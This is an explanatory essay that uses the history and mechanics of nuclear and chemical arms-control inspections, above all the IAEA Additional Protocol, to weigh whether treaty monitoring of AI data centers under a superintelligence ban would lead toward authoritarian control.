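# Intrusive Arms-Control Inspections, National Sovereignty and the Monitoring of AI Data Centers

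## The dispute over policing a ban on superintelligence

Superintelligence usually means an artificial intelligence that would outdo the best human experts at nearly every intellectual task. Nobody has built one yet, but several companies are trying. Some researchers believe that success would leave humanity at the mercy of a system it cannot control, and some of them want governments to ban the attempt by treaty. Critics reply that a ban would need policing everywhere on Earth, which would give whoever did it a frightening amount of power. Defenders of a ban point to arms control. Foreign inspectors have visited nuclear plants, chemical factories and missile bases for decades, and the countries they inspected have remained sovereign.

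### What a ban would forbid, and how anyone would check it

An AI prohibition is an international ban on building superintelligence, or on the large training runs that researchers expect to lead to it. Engineers train a modern AI model by feeding it vast amounts of text and other data while software adjusts billions of numerical settings, called weights, until the model predicts the data well. Anyone who has the weights can then copy the model and run it, a stage called inference. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* makes the best-known case for a ban, want to stop all research on the path to smarter-than-human AI. In *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?*, a page on the book's website, they add that the ban would have to bind governments too, because they do not want a state project to replace the corporate ones.

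Advocates would start with hardware because ideas are hard to police, and a better algorithm can be sent in an email. Compute, the processing power used for training, is physical and currently concentrated in large facilities. The most capable models are trained on many thousands of specialized AI chips working together for weeks or months in a data center, a building or campus with the power supply, networking and cooling that the chips need. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, puts the price of one such chip, Nvidia's H100, at $40,000 in his July 2026 post *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. An H100 can draw 700 watts, so a hundred thousand of them need 70 megawatts before cooling. A site that size has a grid connection and purchase records that lead back to a handful of manufacturers. *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks,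 Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposed controlling AI chips much as governments already control fissile materials and chemical weapons.

A ban also needs verification, which means checking whether a party to an agreement keeps it, by inspection, sensors, data exchange or intelligence. A government that halts its own laboratories will want proof that its rival has halted too, since the rewards for cheating in secret could be enormous. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, a commentary on the Hendrycks paper, wrote that a moratorium would be great if states could achieve it, but that coordination is hard, and harder than usual without reliable ways to verify. Satellites can identify a big data center from its power lines and cooling plant, but they cannot show whether the chips inside are training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions, because the same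 hardware does both. Finding that out requires inspectors or monitoring equipment inside the building.

### The fear of a world policeman

Peter Thiel, who co-founded PayPal and the data-analytics company Palantir, has pressed the objection especially hard. In an October 2024 interview with Peter Robinson for the Hoover Institution, he discussed the Antichrist, the deceiver who in Christian prophecy rules the world shortly before its end. Thiel said that two old works of fiction on the subject failed to explain why humanity would submit. His own explanation is that since 1945 people have lived with weapons terrifying enough to make them want a protector, so a tyrant could rise by constantly talking about Armageddon.

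Thiel then said that stopping anyone from programming AI would require someone to "monitor every keystroke everywhere", and that a body strong enough to do that could control the whole world. He is most troubled that nothing would remain outside such a body, so no rival could check it and nobody could move away from it. He compared the prospect to East Germany with no escape. He thinks people should worry about the catastrophes this body is meant to prevent, but worry more about the world state itself, because it is offered as the solution and so hardly anyone examines it.

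The argument that enforcing a ban on superintelligence would require monitoring every computer user can be made without theology. Much of it depends on the assumption that one person with a computer could build dangerous AI. As long as that takes a data center, the authorities have far fewer places to inspect.

Thiel has often returned to this theme. He told the podcaster Joe Rogan, in a passage reproduced in *Thiel on AI & Racing with China*, that "global compute governance", or regulating AI worldwide through its hardware, sounded even worse to him than the risks it was meant to address. In 2025 he told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat that people who discuss existential risks should also discuss the risk of a "one-world totalitarian state", as Matthew d'Ancona quotes him. In the same interview he called one-world governance people's default political solution. In lectures in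 San Francisco that autumn, according to The Week's *Religion* column, which drew on the *Washington Post*, he described a modern Antichrist as a Luddite who wants to stop all science, someone like the climate activist Greta Thunberg or "Eliezer", meaning Yudkowsky.

*The Pope and the Antichrist*, which Peter Thiel wrote with Sam Wolfe for First Things, adds less to the case than its publicity suggested. The National Catholic Reporter dates the essay to July 13, 2026. Nearly all of it concerns the late Pope Benedict XVI and his hints about the end of the world. It mentions AI once, in a list of dangers that young people fear, next to a warning about the "totalitarian peace and safety" that comes before the biblical apocalypse. The business journalist Nick Lichtenberg, in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet* (2026), read the essay and Thiel's lectures together as describing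 a tyrant who would inherit the treaties, harmonized regulations and coordinated AI moratoriums that well-meaning activists had built. Lichtenberg also remarked that this villain looks exactly like the people who want to regulate Thiel's companies. That may bear on Thiel's motive, but it doesn't affect whether his argument is right.

Joe Lonsdale, who founded Palantir with Thiel, warns in *Taking Thiel Seriously on the Antichrist* against believing that freedom is safe only in the hands of a global sovereign. He credits Thiel with the idea that the United States could itself become a uniform world order. On this view, a single dominant country that ran the inspections might pose the same danger as the United Nations or a new agency.

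Critics made a more down-to-earth version of the charge against Plan A, a scenario that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published in July 2026. In it, the United States and China slow AI development together, under rules that include registering and inspecting chip factories, chip buyers and data centers. Plan A is not quite a ban, since AI would keep improving under a shared ceiling, but the policing problem is much the same. According to Alexander, several people called the scheme an "Orwellian dystopia" or a "global panopticon", after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which one unseen guard could watch any inmate.

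Some critics had a narrower complaint that is harder to dismiss. If people come to run their businesses, their politics and much of their private lives through AI, and nearly all of it runs on machines that governments can inspect, the equipment that detects illegal training runs might also let officials read what citizens ask. Under Plan A, companies would keep no record of consumers' conversations, at least for a limited class of uses, but a government could adopt the monitoring without the privacy rule.

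### Chips, Xanax and nuclear treaties

Yudkowsky and Soares answer that governments already have the power to ban dangerous technologies, as they did with chemical weapons, and already regulate an enormous number of things. They argue that closing down one more research program would greatly affect the AI industry but make little difference to everybody else, and would no more lead to totalitarianism than nuclear arms treaties did. They think superintelligence justifies state intervention under any reasonable standard, though they do not think that standard should be low.

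They say the ban can be unobtrusive because a cutting-edge AI currently needs an extraordinary number of special chips and huge amounts of electricity. They allow that in ten years a consumer laptop might be enough for meaningful AI development if chips and algorithms keep improving, and they argue that humanity should not let them improve that far. An unobtrusive ban therefore depends on acting early and on restricting some research as well as some data centers, not only on counting chips.

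Alexander, who defends Plan A rather than a ban, argues that a rule can do harm directly, by making something scarce or expensive, or through the way officials enforce it. His example of the latter is the American ban on cocaine, which led to no-knock raids, sniffer dogs at airports and drug cartels abroad. He reasons that people who predict a surveillance state must be worried about harm from enforcement, and he sees no reason why chip rules should cause it when the rules for most industries do not.

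He compares regulating chips under Plan A to regulating controlled medicines such as Xanax and Adderall. Drug factories and pharmacies register with the government and submit to inspections, and each sale goes into a database that every doctor in the state can consult. He concedes that the forms and occasional crippling shortages are maddening for doctors and patients, but says most other people never notice the system. He argues that chip factories should be easier to regulate because there are fewer of them and bigger companies own them. He guesses that Plan A would move the chip industry from the middle of American industries to about the 95th percentile in how annoying its regulation is. He counts an end to the training of new open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, as a real loss of freedom, and he accepts that consumer hardware might one day need a tax.

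The Controlled Substances Act covers both Xanax and cocaine, but enforcing it has mostly meant paperwork for Xanax makers and a drug war for cocaine. The most likely reason is that police had to watch only a few licensed firms for Xanax, but anyone willing to grow, smuggle or sell cocaine. Alexander's comparison to Xanax should therefore hold as long as producing dangerous AI takes something on the scale of a factory. Yudkowsky and Soares attach a similar condition to their own reply, and Thiel's point about keystrokes would start to matter if that condition no longer held.

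Alexander also argues that such monitoring already exists. He says the Trump administration imposed rules in January 2026 that require chipmakers to run bank-style identity checks on their customers, and that almost nobody complained. He adds that banks already know who sold him a sandwich. These examples show that monitoring chips would have precedents, but they also show that monitoring can expand with little notice, which a critic of Plan A could fairly cite in support of his own position. Mowshowitz made a similar argument in 2025 about controls on the spread of chips, dismissing talk of a "global totalitarian surveillance state" as nonsense because such controls already exist in many sectors.

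None of this addresses the international half of the objection. American officials inspect pharmacies under laws that American legislators can repeal, whereas a treaty would bring foreign inspectors, or sensors that foreigners trust, into places where a country keeps some of its most valuable secrets. Arms control, which Yudkowsky and Soares mention in passing, is the better comparison for that.

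### The argument from precedent

Defenders of a ban on superintelligence build their argument on arms-control inspections, and three regimes matter most. The Additional Protocol, an agreement that a state signs with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), lets the agency's inspectors go beyond the nuclear sites they routinely visit. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets one member state demand an inspection of any place in another. New START, a treaty between the United States and Russia, which expired in February 2026, opened each side's bases for long-range nuclear weapons to the other's inspectors.

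1. The three regimes were intrusive: they gave outsiders access that a state would normally refuse, at short notice or in sensitive places.
2. The states under them stayed sovereign, keeping their legal independence and the authority over their own territory.
3. The regimes did not lead toward authoritarian control, meaning power over people that escapes consent, law and removal, whether a state or an international body holds it.
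4. Monitoring data centers would be like these regimes in the respects that kept them from leading there.

Therefore the monitoring of data centers need not lead to authoritarian control either.

The words "need not" make this a modest conclusion. Three successful regimes would show that intrusive inspection *can* coexist with free and independent countries, but not how often it does, whereas Thiel is describing a tendency. Still, he can hardly object to the test. In the Hoover conversation he himself listed the control of nuclear weapons among the matters that pull decisions up to the top, and he took his phrase for the temptation, "one world or none", from a 1946 film. Eighty years later, fear of the bomb has led to an inspectorate in Vienna and several treaties, but no world government.

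The nuclear regime survived in its mild form partly because the great powers tolerated its failures. Mowshowitz notes that North Korea bet, correctly, that no one would escalate far enough to stop it. The world lived with one more nuclear state. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right about superintelligence, a regime that misses a single offender has failed completely, and the pressure to inspect more closely and in more places would be stronger than it ever was with uranium. The amount of failure a ban could tolerate may matter more than any similarity between chips and centrifuges.

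The argument fails if any of its four premises is false. Whether the regimes were intrusive depends on what inspectors could demand and what they saw in practice. The sections on the meaning of intrusiveness, the Additional Protocol, the Chemical Weapons Convention and New START cover this. The section on sovereignty examines whether states kept it, which depends partly on which meaning of the word is used. Two sections examine the claim about authoritarian control. One covers whether inspections gave governments more power over their own citizens, and the other covers whether strong states used inspections against weaker ones, which also bears on sovereignty.

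The comparison between data centers and the sites arms inspectors visit is probably the weakest premise. Arms inspectors mostly look for physical items such as warheads, missiles and undeclared uranium. Chemical plants are an intermediate case, since equipment that makes pesticides can also serve a weapons program. In a data center, inspectors would be looking for a forbidden calculation on machines that also do lawful work and hold other people's confidential data. Other sections cover what inspectors could check in data centers and when monitoring would have to reach beyond large sites.

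## What makes an inspection intrusive

An inspection can be intrusive in one way and not in another, which complicates the argument from precedent, since it starts by calling three arms-control regimes intrusive. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) recounts how thirty American inspectors lived for thirteen years beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk and watched every truck that left the gate. They had no right to roam the assembly halls. An inspector who arrives at a day's notice and leaves the next evening may see far more of a building.

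### The separate dimensions

Notice is the time between the announcement of an inspection and the inspectors' arrival. It matters most when the inspected party can move the evidence. A crew can drive a missile away overnight, but uranium dust can linger in a building for years.

Inspections also differ in where inspectors may go. Many are limited to declared sites, which a state has reported under a treaty and opened to inspection. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) found that the IAEA's older system, which concentrated on declared nuclear facilities, repeatedly missed undeclared ones. Access to undeclared sites does the most to catch a careful cheat. Governments also have the most reason to dislike it, because they cannot prepare every building in the country for foreign visitors.

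Some agreements let the host refuse or postpone a visit. Under others, inspectors come automatically, on a timetable or up to a yearly quota, so nobody has to accuse the host of anything first.

Once inside, inspectors may be allowed only to look, or they may also be allowed to count, measure, take samples and question staff. Samples can reveal past work, since residue can remain after the work has ended. Interviews intrude most directly on individuals, and an employee in a police state may have good reason to fear the consequences of a candid answer.

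How long inspectors stay is separate from how deep their access goes. *Coming to Terms with Security* (2023), published by the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, treats continuous monitoring of a factory gate separately from on-site inspections. It lists both among the methods of the INF Treaty, the 1987 agreement on intermediate-range missiles that put American inspectors in Votkinsk.

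Intrusiveness also depends on who employs the inspectors. Officers of a rival power know which secrets they would like to learn, and will report anything they notice to their own military. The staff of an international body are supposed to serve all its members, which reassures a host only if it trusts them to keep its information from the other members. Some inspections also allow managed access, which lets the host cover equipment or papers unrelated to compliance, provided the inspectors can still answer their question.

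Arms-control regimes are intrusive in different ways. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows inspections on demand, called challenge inspections, at any location, but the host may manage what inspectors see there. New START let a rival's officers visit only the bases on an agreed list.

### Watching a site and watching a population

Inspectors check whether a place or object is as the treaty requires. Surveillance of a population, which Thiel fears, records what people say, where they go or whom they meet, including people with no connection to the regulated activity. One way to tell the two apart is to consider whether the record would still serve its purpose if all information about people were removed.

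The IAEA keeps cameras running all year at declared nuclear facilities. They pass this test because the agency is checking whether anyone has moved nuclear material, which it could do from footage with blurred faces. But the plant's employees still appear on film every working day, and a security service that obtained the recordings could learn who was on shift with whom. The cameras therefore put a small workforce under some surveillance as a by-product, and the harm this could do depends on who holds the footage.

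Environmental sampling, such as wiping dust from a surface, is harder to judge when inspectors do it away from declared sites. They may visit a warehouse whose owner has nothing to do with nuclear energy. The visit is a real but brief imposition, and a particle of enriched uranium is evidence of an industrial process rather than of a person's opinions or movements.

Monitoring can cover the whole planet without becoming surveillance of people. The organization preparing for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty runs a network of 337 facilities that detect explosions and sample the air for radioactive particles. Aircraft flying under the Open Skies Treaty could photograph a member state's entire territory, but the treaty limited image resolution to about 30 centimeters, which is enough to tell a tank from a truck and far too coarse to recognize a face.

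Conversely, equipment in a single building can be used to monitor a population. A device in a telephone exchange could record a whole city's calls. A data center that answers customers' questions is more like the exchange than the missile factory in this respect, so confining inspectors to a short list of large buildings would not by itself protect the public. Under the test above, equipment could log how the chips are working but not what customers type.

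### From the Baruch Plan to Votkinsk

The first American plan for policing nuclear technology went much further than inspection. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch proposed to the UN Atomic Energy Commission that an international authority should control atomic energy and have the right to own and manage the plants. According to a history by OSTI, the US Energy Department's office of scientific information, his one major change to an earlier American draft was to add "immediate and certain" punishment for violators, which no member of the Security Council could veto. Supporters of international ownership thought inspectors alone would be too weak. One speaker later told the UN General Assembly that if nuclear plants and materials stayed in national hands, no inspection system could be stronger than the good faith of the nations that held them. Baruch's plan came closer to the global authority Thiel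 fears than any inspection regime since.

The Soviet Union blocked the Baruch Plan without rejecting inspection outright. At the UN Security Council's *Hundred and Sixth Meeting* (1947), the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko objected that the plan would preserve an American monopoly, postpone the prohibition of atomic bombs, let an international body own plants, and remove the great powers' veto over sanctions. But he was willing to let a control body decide inspection matters by majority vote. Soviet cables in Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* show that Stalin had approved a proposal for "special inspection bodies" in November 1946.

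These concessions may have been worth little. Stalin had ordered a crash program to build the bomb in August 1945, and Gromyko concluded decades later that Stalin would never have given it up. In July 1946, according to N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control*, Gromyko told a closed committee that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection. According to an American chronology in ICAAD's nuclear archive, the negotiating powers summed up the deadlock in October 1949 as one between a majority that put world security above sovereignty and a Soviet Union that insisted on its own sovereignty.

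Seismologists could not always tell an underground nuclear test from an earthquake, so a complete test ban required visits to the sites of suspicious tremors. By the end of 1962, the dispute had narrowed to how many visits to allow each year. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, accepted the principle of inspections after the Cuban missile crisis and offered two or three a year, believing that the American negotiator had hinted at two to four. Kennedy (1963) explained in his *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* that the negotiator reported mentioning only eight to ten, already down from a range of twelve to twenty.

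To make the visits less alarming, Kennedy offered any reasonable precaution against spying during the journey, provided that the inspectors could confirm they had reached the right place and could work freely inside a limited area. He would not confine inspections to earthquake zones, because an unexplained tremor where earthquakes are rare would be especially suspicious. He admitted that such a tremor might occur at the site of a secret defense installation, and hoped that some arrangement could cover that case. Khrushchev replied that inspection in general "is not necessary" and that he had agreed to a quota only for the sake of a treaty.

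The West and the Soviet Union never agreed on the number of inspections. In April 1963 Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, sent Khrushchev a joint letter, transmitted in the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in the Soviet Union* (1963). It put the Western demand at seven inspections and the Soviet offer at three, and suggested a quota spread over several years. *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*, a press report in Papers Past, said the quota was believed to be 30 inspections over seven years. The two sides had not settled how an inspection would work, either. Moscow wanted to agree on the number first, and the West on the procedures.

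The treaty they signed that summer did not cover underground tests, the only kind that required visits. Daley (2026) argues in *Proving the Negative* that neither side's proposed number of visits came from a technical expert, and that both were political judgments about how much uncertainty a government should accept. He adds that inspections created opportunities for espionage as well as assurance. The visits would have been mild by the dimensions above, since a few inspectors would have come a few times a year to an area marked out in advance. The Soviet government still found them hard to accept, probably because the inspectors would have worked for the other side and the country around the site held many secrets.

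Under Mikhail Gorbachev, Moscow agreed to much more intrusive inspections. The INF Treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles of intermediate range. The Votkinsk plant had assembled one of these, the SS-20, and went on building a permitted longer-range missile whose first stage looked much the same from outside. Resident American inspectors checked that no SS-20 left among the permitted missiles. Soviet inspectors had the same right at a Hercules plant in Utah.

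Baker observes that all the strongest nuclear verification systems grew out of weaker ones. For instance, the two powers let inspectors see intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones. He recommends the same path for AI, beginning with an incomplete system whose gaps governments could close quickly if they found the political will. A supporter of a ban can take this as evidence that states come to tolerate inspectors, while someone who shares Thiel's fears can take it as a plan for gradual expansion.

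Intrusive inspection has declined since the 1990s. In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Tefera, Kumar and colleagues (2026) examined 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 and found 17 new ones with verified compliance in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s. Nearly 40% of the agreements had no oversight. Their definition of verified compliance requires an independent body with access rights, but their examples include the INF Treaty, under which the parties inspected each other, so the counts are looser than the definition. Even so, the decline is clear enough. The resident inspectors left, the INF Treaty collapsed in 2019, and New START ended with no successor.

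### Scoring verification

The Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University keeps a database of arms-control agreements, and in April 2026 it invited about 60 specialists and students to spend two days working with it. One team, Miars, Riley and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Quantify*, gave 31 agreements a verification-intensity score from 0 to 100. Six variables go into it:

- the number of verification mechanisms
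- the depth of access
- the independence of the inspectors
- whether inspections start automatically or the host can delay or reject them
- provisions on national technical means, a state's own satellites and other sensors
- how many phases of a weapon's life the checks cover

The team gave the number of mechanisms and the depth of access a weight of 2.0 each, gave automatic triggers and phase coverage 1.5 each, and weighted the other two less. Some of the results were:

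| Agreement | Subject | Score |
|---|---|---|
| START I (1991) | US and Soviet long-range nuclear weapons | 58.69 |
| New START (2010) | US and Russian long-range nuclear weapons | 56.84 |
| INF Treaty (1987) | US and Soviet intermediate-range missiles | 53.74 |
| JCPOA (2015) | Iran's nuclear program | 48.82 |
| Open Skies Treaty (1992) | Observation flights over members' territory | 36.47 |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Germ weapons | 18.82 |
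| Antarctic Treaty (1959) | Military activity in Antarctica | 17.35 |
| Seabed Treaty (1971) | Nuclear weapons on the ocean floor | 13.82 |

Treaties on more dangerous weapons scored about 14 points higher on average, though the Biological Weapons Convention is an exception. Miars and colleagues think politics explains the scores better than danger does. The top three treaties were between Washington and Moscow, and each could demand the same access it gave. Agreements among many states had weaker verification, even for equally dangerous weapons. An AI prohibition would need many members, so it could not simply copy the two-party bargains behind the most intrusive examples.

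Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues (2026), in *Who Watches?*, found that in treaties between two states, the parties inspected each other in 58 of 61 verification mechanisms. In treaties with more members, 53% of mechanisms worked that way and the rest relied on an international body. International bodies carried out nine of the 13 checks classed as challenges, though that sample is small. They also tended to have access to wider areas, while states inspecting each other looked more closely at particular items. Leklem and Maheshwari, using the same 99 mechanisms, found that international bodies used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states inspecting each other did. A worldwide treaty would therefore probably rely more on permanent staff and continuous monitoring equipment than on visits by rival states, which makes it more important who holds the recordings.

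The intensity score is a poor measure of intrusiveness, which it was not designed to measure. None of its six variables covers how much notice the host gets, how long inspectors stay, or what the host may hide. New START scores higher than the INF Treaty, even though only the INF Treaty had resident inspectors at a factory gate. A new data exchange can raise the score by adding a mechanism, without letting inspectors into another building. Independent inspectors also raise the score, although many governments would find a neutral official less intrusive than an officer of a rival army.

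The weights are also a matter of judgment, and the team built an interactive tool that lets users change them and see how the ranking changes. The scores reflect what treaties provide for, so a right that nobody ever used can count as much as one that inspectors used every month. They also do not measure how inspections affected the countries and people under them. *Who Watches the Watchers*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that deciding who watches and who is watched also decides who has authority and who has obligations. Two treaties could score the same even if one bound equals and the other let strong states inspect a weak one that had no comparable right.

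## Nuclear inspections under the IAEA Additional Protocol

Nearly every country has agreed to some form of nuclear safeguards, the IAEA's system for checking that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. On June 30, 2025, 191 states had a safeguards agreement in force, and 144 of those also had an Additional Protocol, according to the agency's report *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). An ordinary agreement mainly lets inspectors check the material a state has reported, while the Protocol also helps them look for what the state has left out. Governments accepted the Protocol only after the ordinary system failed badly in Iraq.

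### Auditing declared material

The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty requires members without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards. Most did so by signing an agreement modeled on the document INFCIRC/153. *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2026) reprints this model and the model for the Protocol.

Inspections under INFCIRC/153 resemble a financial audit. The state keeps accounts of its uranium and plutonium and reports each month's changes within 30 days of the month's end. Inspectors check the accounts against the material itself, which they may measure and sample. If the state has agreed, they may also attach seals and install cameras. On routine visits they may enter only "strategic points", which the state and the IAEA agree on beforehand.

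The model agreement also caps the time that inspectors may spend. A reactor may receive at most 50 inspector-days of routine inspection a year, a sixth of a 300-day "man-year". For plants that handle plutonium or uranium enriched beyond 5%, the annual cap is 30 × √E inspector-days or 450, whichever is greater. E is the larger of the plant's stock and yearly throughput, measured in "effective kilograms". For plutonium, these are ordinary kilograms. For enriched uranium, the weight is multiplied by the square of the enrichment, so 100 kilograms at 90% count as 81. A plant with 400 kilograms of plutonium could receive up to 600 inspector-days a year, and a plant with four times as much only 1,200.

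Short-notice inspections predate the Additional Protocol. Under the older agreements, inspectors usually give between a day and a week of notice, depending on how sensitive the plant is, and may make some routine visits without notice. But these agreements give the agency little power to inspect places that the state has not declared. The agency can ask for a "special inspection" elsewhere if it finds the state's information inadequate, but it must consult the state and obtain its agreement, and disputes go to the agency's Board of Governors or to arbitration. The agency has hardly ever used this power, and North Korea refused a special inspection in 1993.

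### Iraq's hidden program

Iraq had an INFCIRC/153 agreement. Inspectors regularly checked the fuel of its research reactors at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, and found nothing wrong. After the Gulf War of 1991, the UN Security Council required Iraq to let inspectors search the country for nuclear weapons work. They found a large secret program to enrich uranium, which means raising the share of the rare isotope that sustains a chain reaction. The program relied mainly on calutrons, electromagnetic machines that American engineers had used to enrich uranium for the Hiroshima bomb and later abandoned as inefficient. Some of the secret work had taken place at Tuwaitha, in buildings that inspectors had no right to enter on routine inspections.

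The IAEA had been checking whether Iraq's declaration was correct, when it was more important to know whether the declaration was complete. The agency already had the legal "right and obligation" to ensure that safeguards covered all nuclear material in peaceful use, but it had little information about anything a state chose not to declare and few ways to go and look.

The agency's staff split their reforms into measures they could take under existing agreements and measures that needed new legal authority. A committee open to all member states negotiated the second group in 1996 and 1997. One volume of the *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and Houck, 2010) covers the committee's work. The Board, made up of 35 governments, approved the resulting Model Additional Protocol in May 1997, and the agency published it as INFCIRC/540.

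A state with a comprehensive safeguards agreement may decline to sign an Additional Protocol, but if it signs, it must accept every measure in the Model Additional Protocol. The five nuclear-weapon states under the Non-Proliferation Treaty may choose which measures to accept, so the United States was able to add a national security exclusion.

### What a state must declare

Under the Protocol, a state must describe its whole nuclear industry, including parts that never handle nuclear material. It must provide a map of each nuclear site and a general description of every building on it, including the canteen. It must also report its uranium mines, any large stocks of raw uranium, and the workshops that make certain specialized items, such as the rotor tubes for centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas.

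A state must also describe any research and development related to the nuclear fuel cycle that it funds, authorizes or controls, wherever the work takes place, even if no uranium is involved. The fuel cycle runs from uranium processing through enrichment and reactors to the reprocessing of used fuel. For private research that it does not control, the state need only make "every reasonable effort" to report work on enrichment, reprocessing or certain highly radioactive wastes. Theoretical and basic scientific research is exempt.

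Yudkowsky and Soares want to stop research as well as large training runs. Under these clauses, governments have already accepted a duty to report applied research before it produces anything dangerous, but reporting a project is much less demanding than abandoning it. The drafters also excluded theoretical research, which is roughly where work on a new training algorithm would begin.

Each state must submit its first declaration within 180 days of the Protocol's entry into force and update it by May 15 each year. It must also report exports of specialized nuclear equipment to the agency every quarter. If the agency asks, the importing state must confirm what the exporter reported, so the exporter's report could expose a purchase that the importing government wants to hide. Each state must also submit its general plans for developing its fuel cycle over the next ten years.

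The Board can amend the lists of reportable activities and equipment on the advice of a working group of experts. Changes take effect four months later, without each state's ratification. The lists are technical, but people who worry that inspection regimes grow by small steps could reasonably cite this clause.

### Where inspectors may go, and what they may do

Complementary access is the short-notice access that the Protocol adds to routine inspections. The agency must normally give at least 24 hours' written notice, stating its reasons and planned activities. According to the Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements*, this rule applies to "any location specified by the Agency" beyond the declared sites. If inspectors are already at a nuclear site for another purpose, they can ask to see any other place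 on that site at two hours' notice, or less in exceptional circumstances, which is too little time to empty a laboratory and clean it properly.

Inspectors' rights depend on the type of place:

| Place | Grounds for a visit | What inspectors may do | If the state cannot provide access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any place on a nuclear site | None needed; the agency selects | Look, take environmental samples, measure radiation, apply seals | No substitute allowed |
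| Mines and declared stocks of raw uranium or certain wastes | None needed; the agency selects | Also count items, sample the material and read records about it | No substitute allowed |
| Dismantled nuclear facilities | To confirm that they are out of use | Same as on a nuclear site | No substitute allowed |
| Declared research centers and equipment makers outside nuclear sites | A question or inconsistency in the declaration | Look, take environmental samples, measure radiation, read production and shipping records | The state must try to satisfy the agency by other means |
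| Anywhere else the agency names | A question or inconsistency in the declaration | Take environmental samples; look around and measure radiation only if these do not settle the matter | The state must try to offer adjacent places or other means |

The last row goes furthest, because the model text makes no exception for military bases or private property. But it also leaves the state the most discretion. A government that says it cannot open a building must make "every reasonable effort" to satisfy the agency, for instance by allowing samples from the street outside. The agency and the state may well disagree about what is reasonable, and the inspectors have no power to force entry.

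The Protocol forbids the agency to check declarations "mechanistically or systematically", so inspectors cannot visit each declared laboratory in turn, as they do with stocks of plutonium. The rule spares states a costly and unwelcome second set of routine inspections. As a result, inspectors probably never visit most declared workshops and research centers.

The agency therefore has to choose where to look. To plan inspections in a particular state, its staff identify the routes by which that state could obtain material for a bomb and estimate how long each would take. They put the most effort into routes that involve the most sensitive material or take two years or less. Complementary access is one of their main field tools for detecting undeclared steps along a route. By mid-2025, the IAEA had prepared or updated these plans for 45 states under its latest method. It expected the number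 of visits to stay the same or fall in almost all of them.

A state may ask for managed access to protect commercial secrets, to meet safety or security requirements, or to avoid spreading knowledge that would help others build weapons, such as a centrifuge design that an inspector could memorize. A plant might cover a control panel or lead inspectors along a fixed route. The arrangement must still allow the agency to do whatever it needs to give "credible assurance" that nothing undeclared is there. Brazil and the agency had a similar dispute in 2004 over screens around Brazilian centrifuges, although Brazil had no Protocol and it arose under the country's ordinary safeguards agreement.

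A state can also object to a particular inspector. Under the ordinary agreements, the agency proposes a name and needs the state's consent, and it can refer repeated refusals that impede inspections to the Board. Under the Protocol, once the Board has approved an official as an inspector, that person may work in the country unless the government rejects him or her within three months. The government must also issue visas that allow repeated entry for at least a year, so it cannot delay inspections by processing visas slowly. It does not have to give a reason for a rejection, so it can exclude an inspector it suspects of spying, but also one who is too effective.

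The Protocol's broadest power is wide-area environmental sampling. Inspectors would collect air, water, soil or vegetation at many points across a region to look for traces of undeclared nuclear work, without having to suspect a particular building. The Board must first approve the technique and its procedures, and the agency must then consult the state concerned. The Board is not known to have given this approval, so the power seems to be unused. Governments have been willing to accept searches of particular places, but apparently not yet of whole regions.

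### One visit from request to report

The IAEA keeps its findings about individual states confidential, so an invented case is the easiest way to show how a visit unfolds. Suppose a country has declared a workshop that makes centrifuge rotor tubes. Another country's quarterly report lists a shipment of centrifuge parts to that workshop, far more than its declared output could use. The agency asks the importing government to confirm the shipment. The government has 60 days to reply, and its figures do not match the exporter's.

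The agency then asks the state for an explanation. It could visit first if it thought delay would defeat the purpose of the visit, but it may not draw any conclusion until the state has had a chance to respond. The explanation is vague, so the agency sends written notice that inspectors will arrive the next day to examine production records and take samples. The inspectors, who already hold visas, arrive during working hours, as the Protocol requires. Government officials accompany them but may not delay them.

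The company is worried about revealing its manufacturing methods and asks for managed access. Both sides agree that the company may cover the settings on one machine, because inspectors can count the finished tubes and read the shipping records without seeing those settings. The inspectors wipe cotton cloths over several surfaces to collect samples. If the workshop has never handled uranium, the samples should contain no enriched uranium particles.

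The samples go to laboratories that include the agency's own at Seibersdorf, near Vienna. The agency must tell the government what its inspectors did within 60 days of the visit, and must report the answer to its question within 30 days of establishing it. If a sample contains enriched uranium, the government will have to explain how it got there. The explanation may be innocent, such as contaminated secondhand equipment. If the dispute drags on, the Director General can take it to the Board, which can find the state in breach and report it to the UN Security Council. The inspectors cannot close the workshop or seize anything.

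### A small inspectorate

The agency monitors all this with few people. *The Atomic Agency Reveals the World's Nuclear Accounts*, a summary of the agency's annual safeguards statement by the Egyptian news outlet Sada El-Balad, reports that it carried out nearly 3,000 verifications in the field in 2025, at more than 1,400 nuclear facilities and other locations. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) reports that the agency also collected nearly 1,000 samples that year, maintained nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras, bought more than 2,800 commercial satellite images and checked more than 24,000 seals. The agency's head of safeguards told Nuclear Engineering International that inspectors spent over 14,000 days in the field in 2023, which is about ten days for each facility or location counted in 2025.

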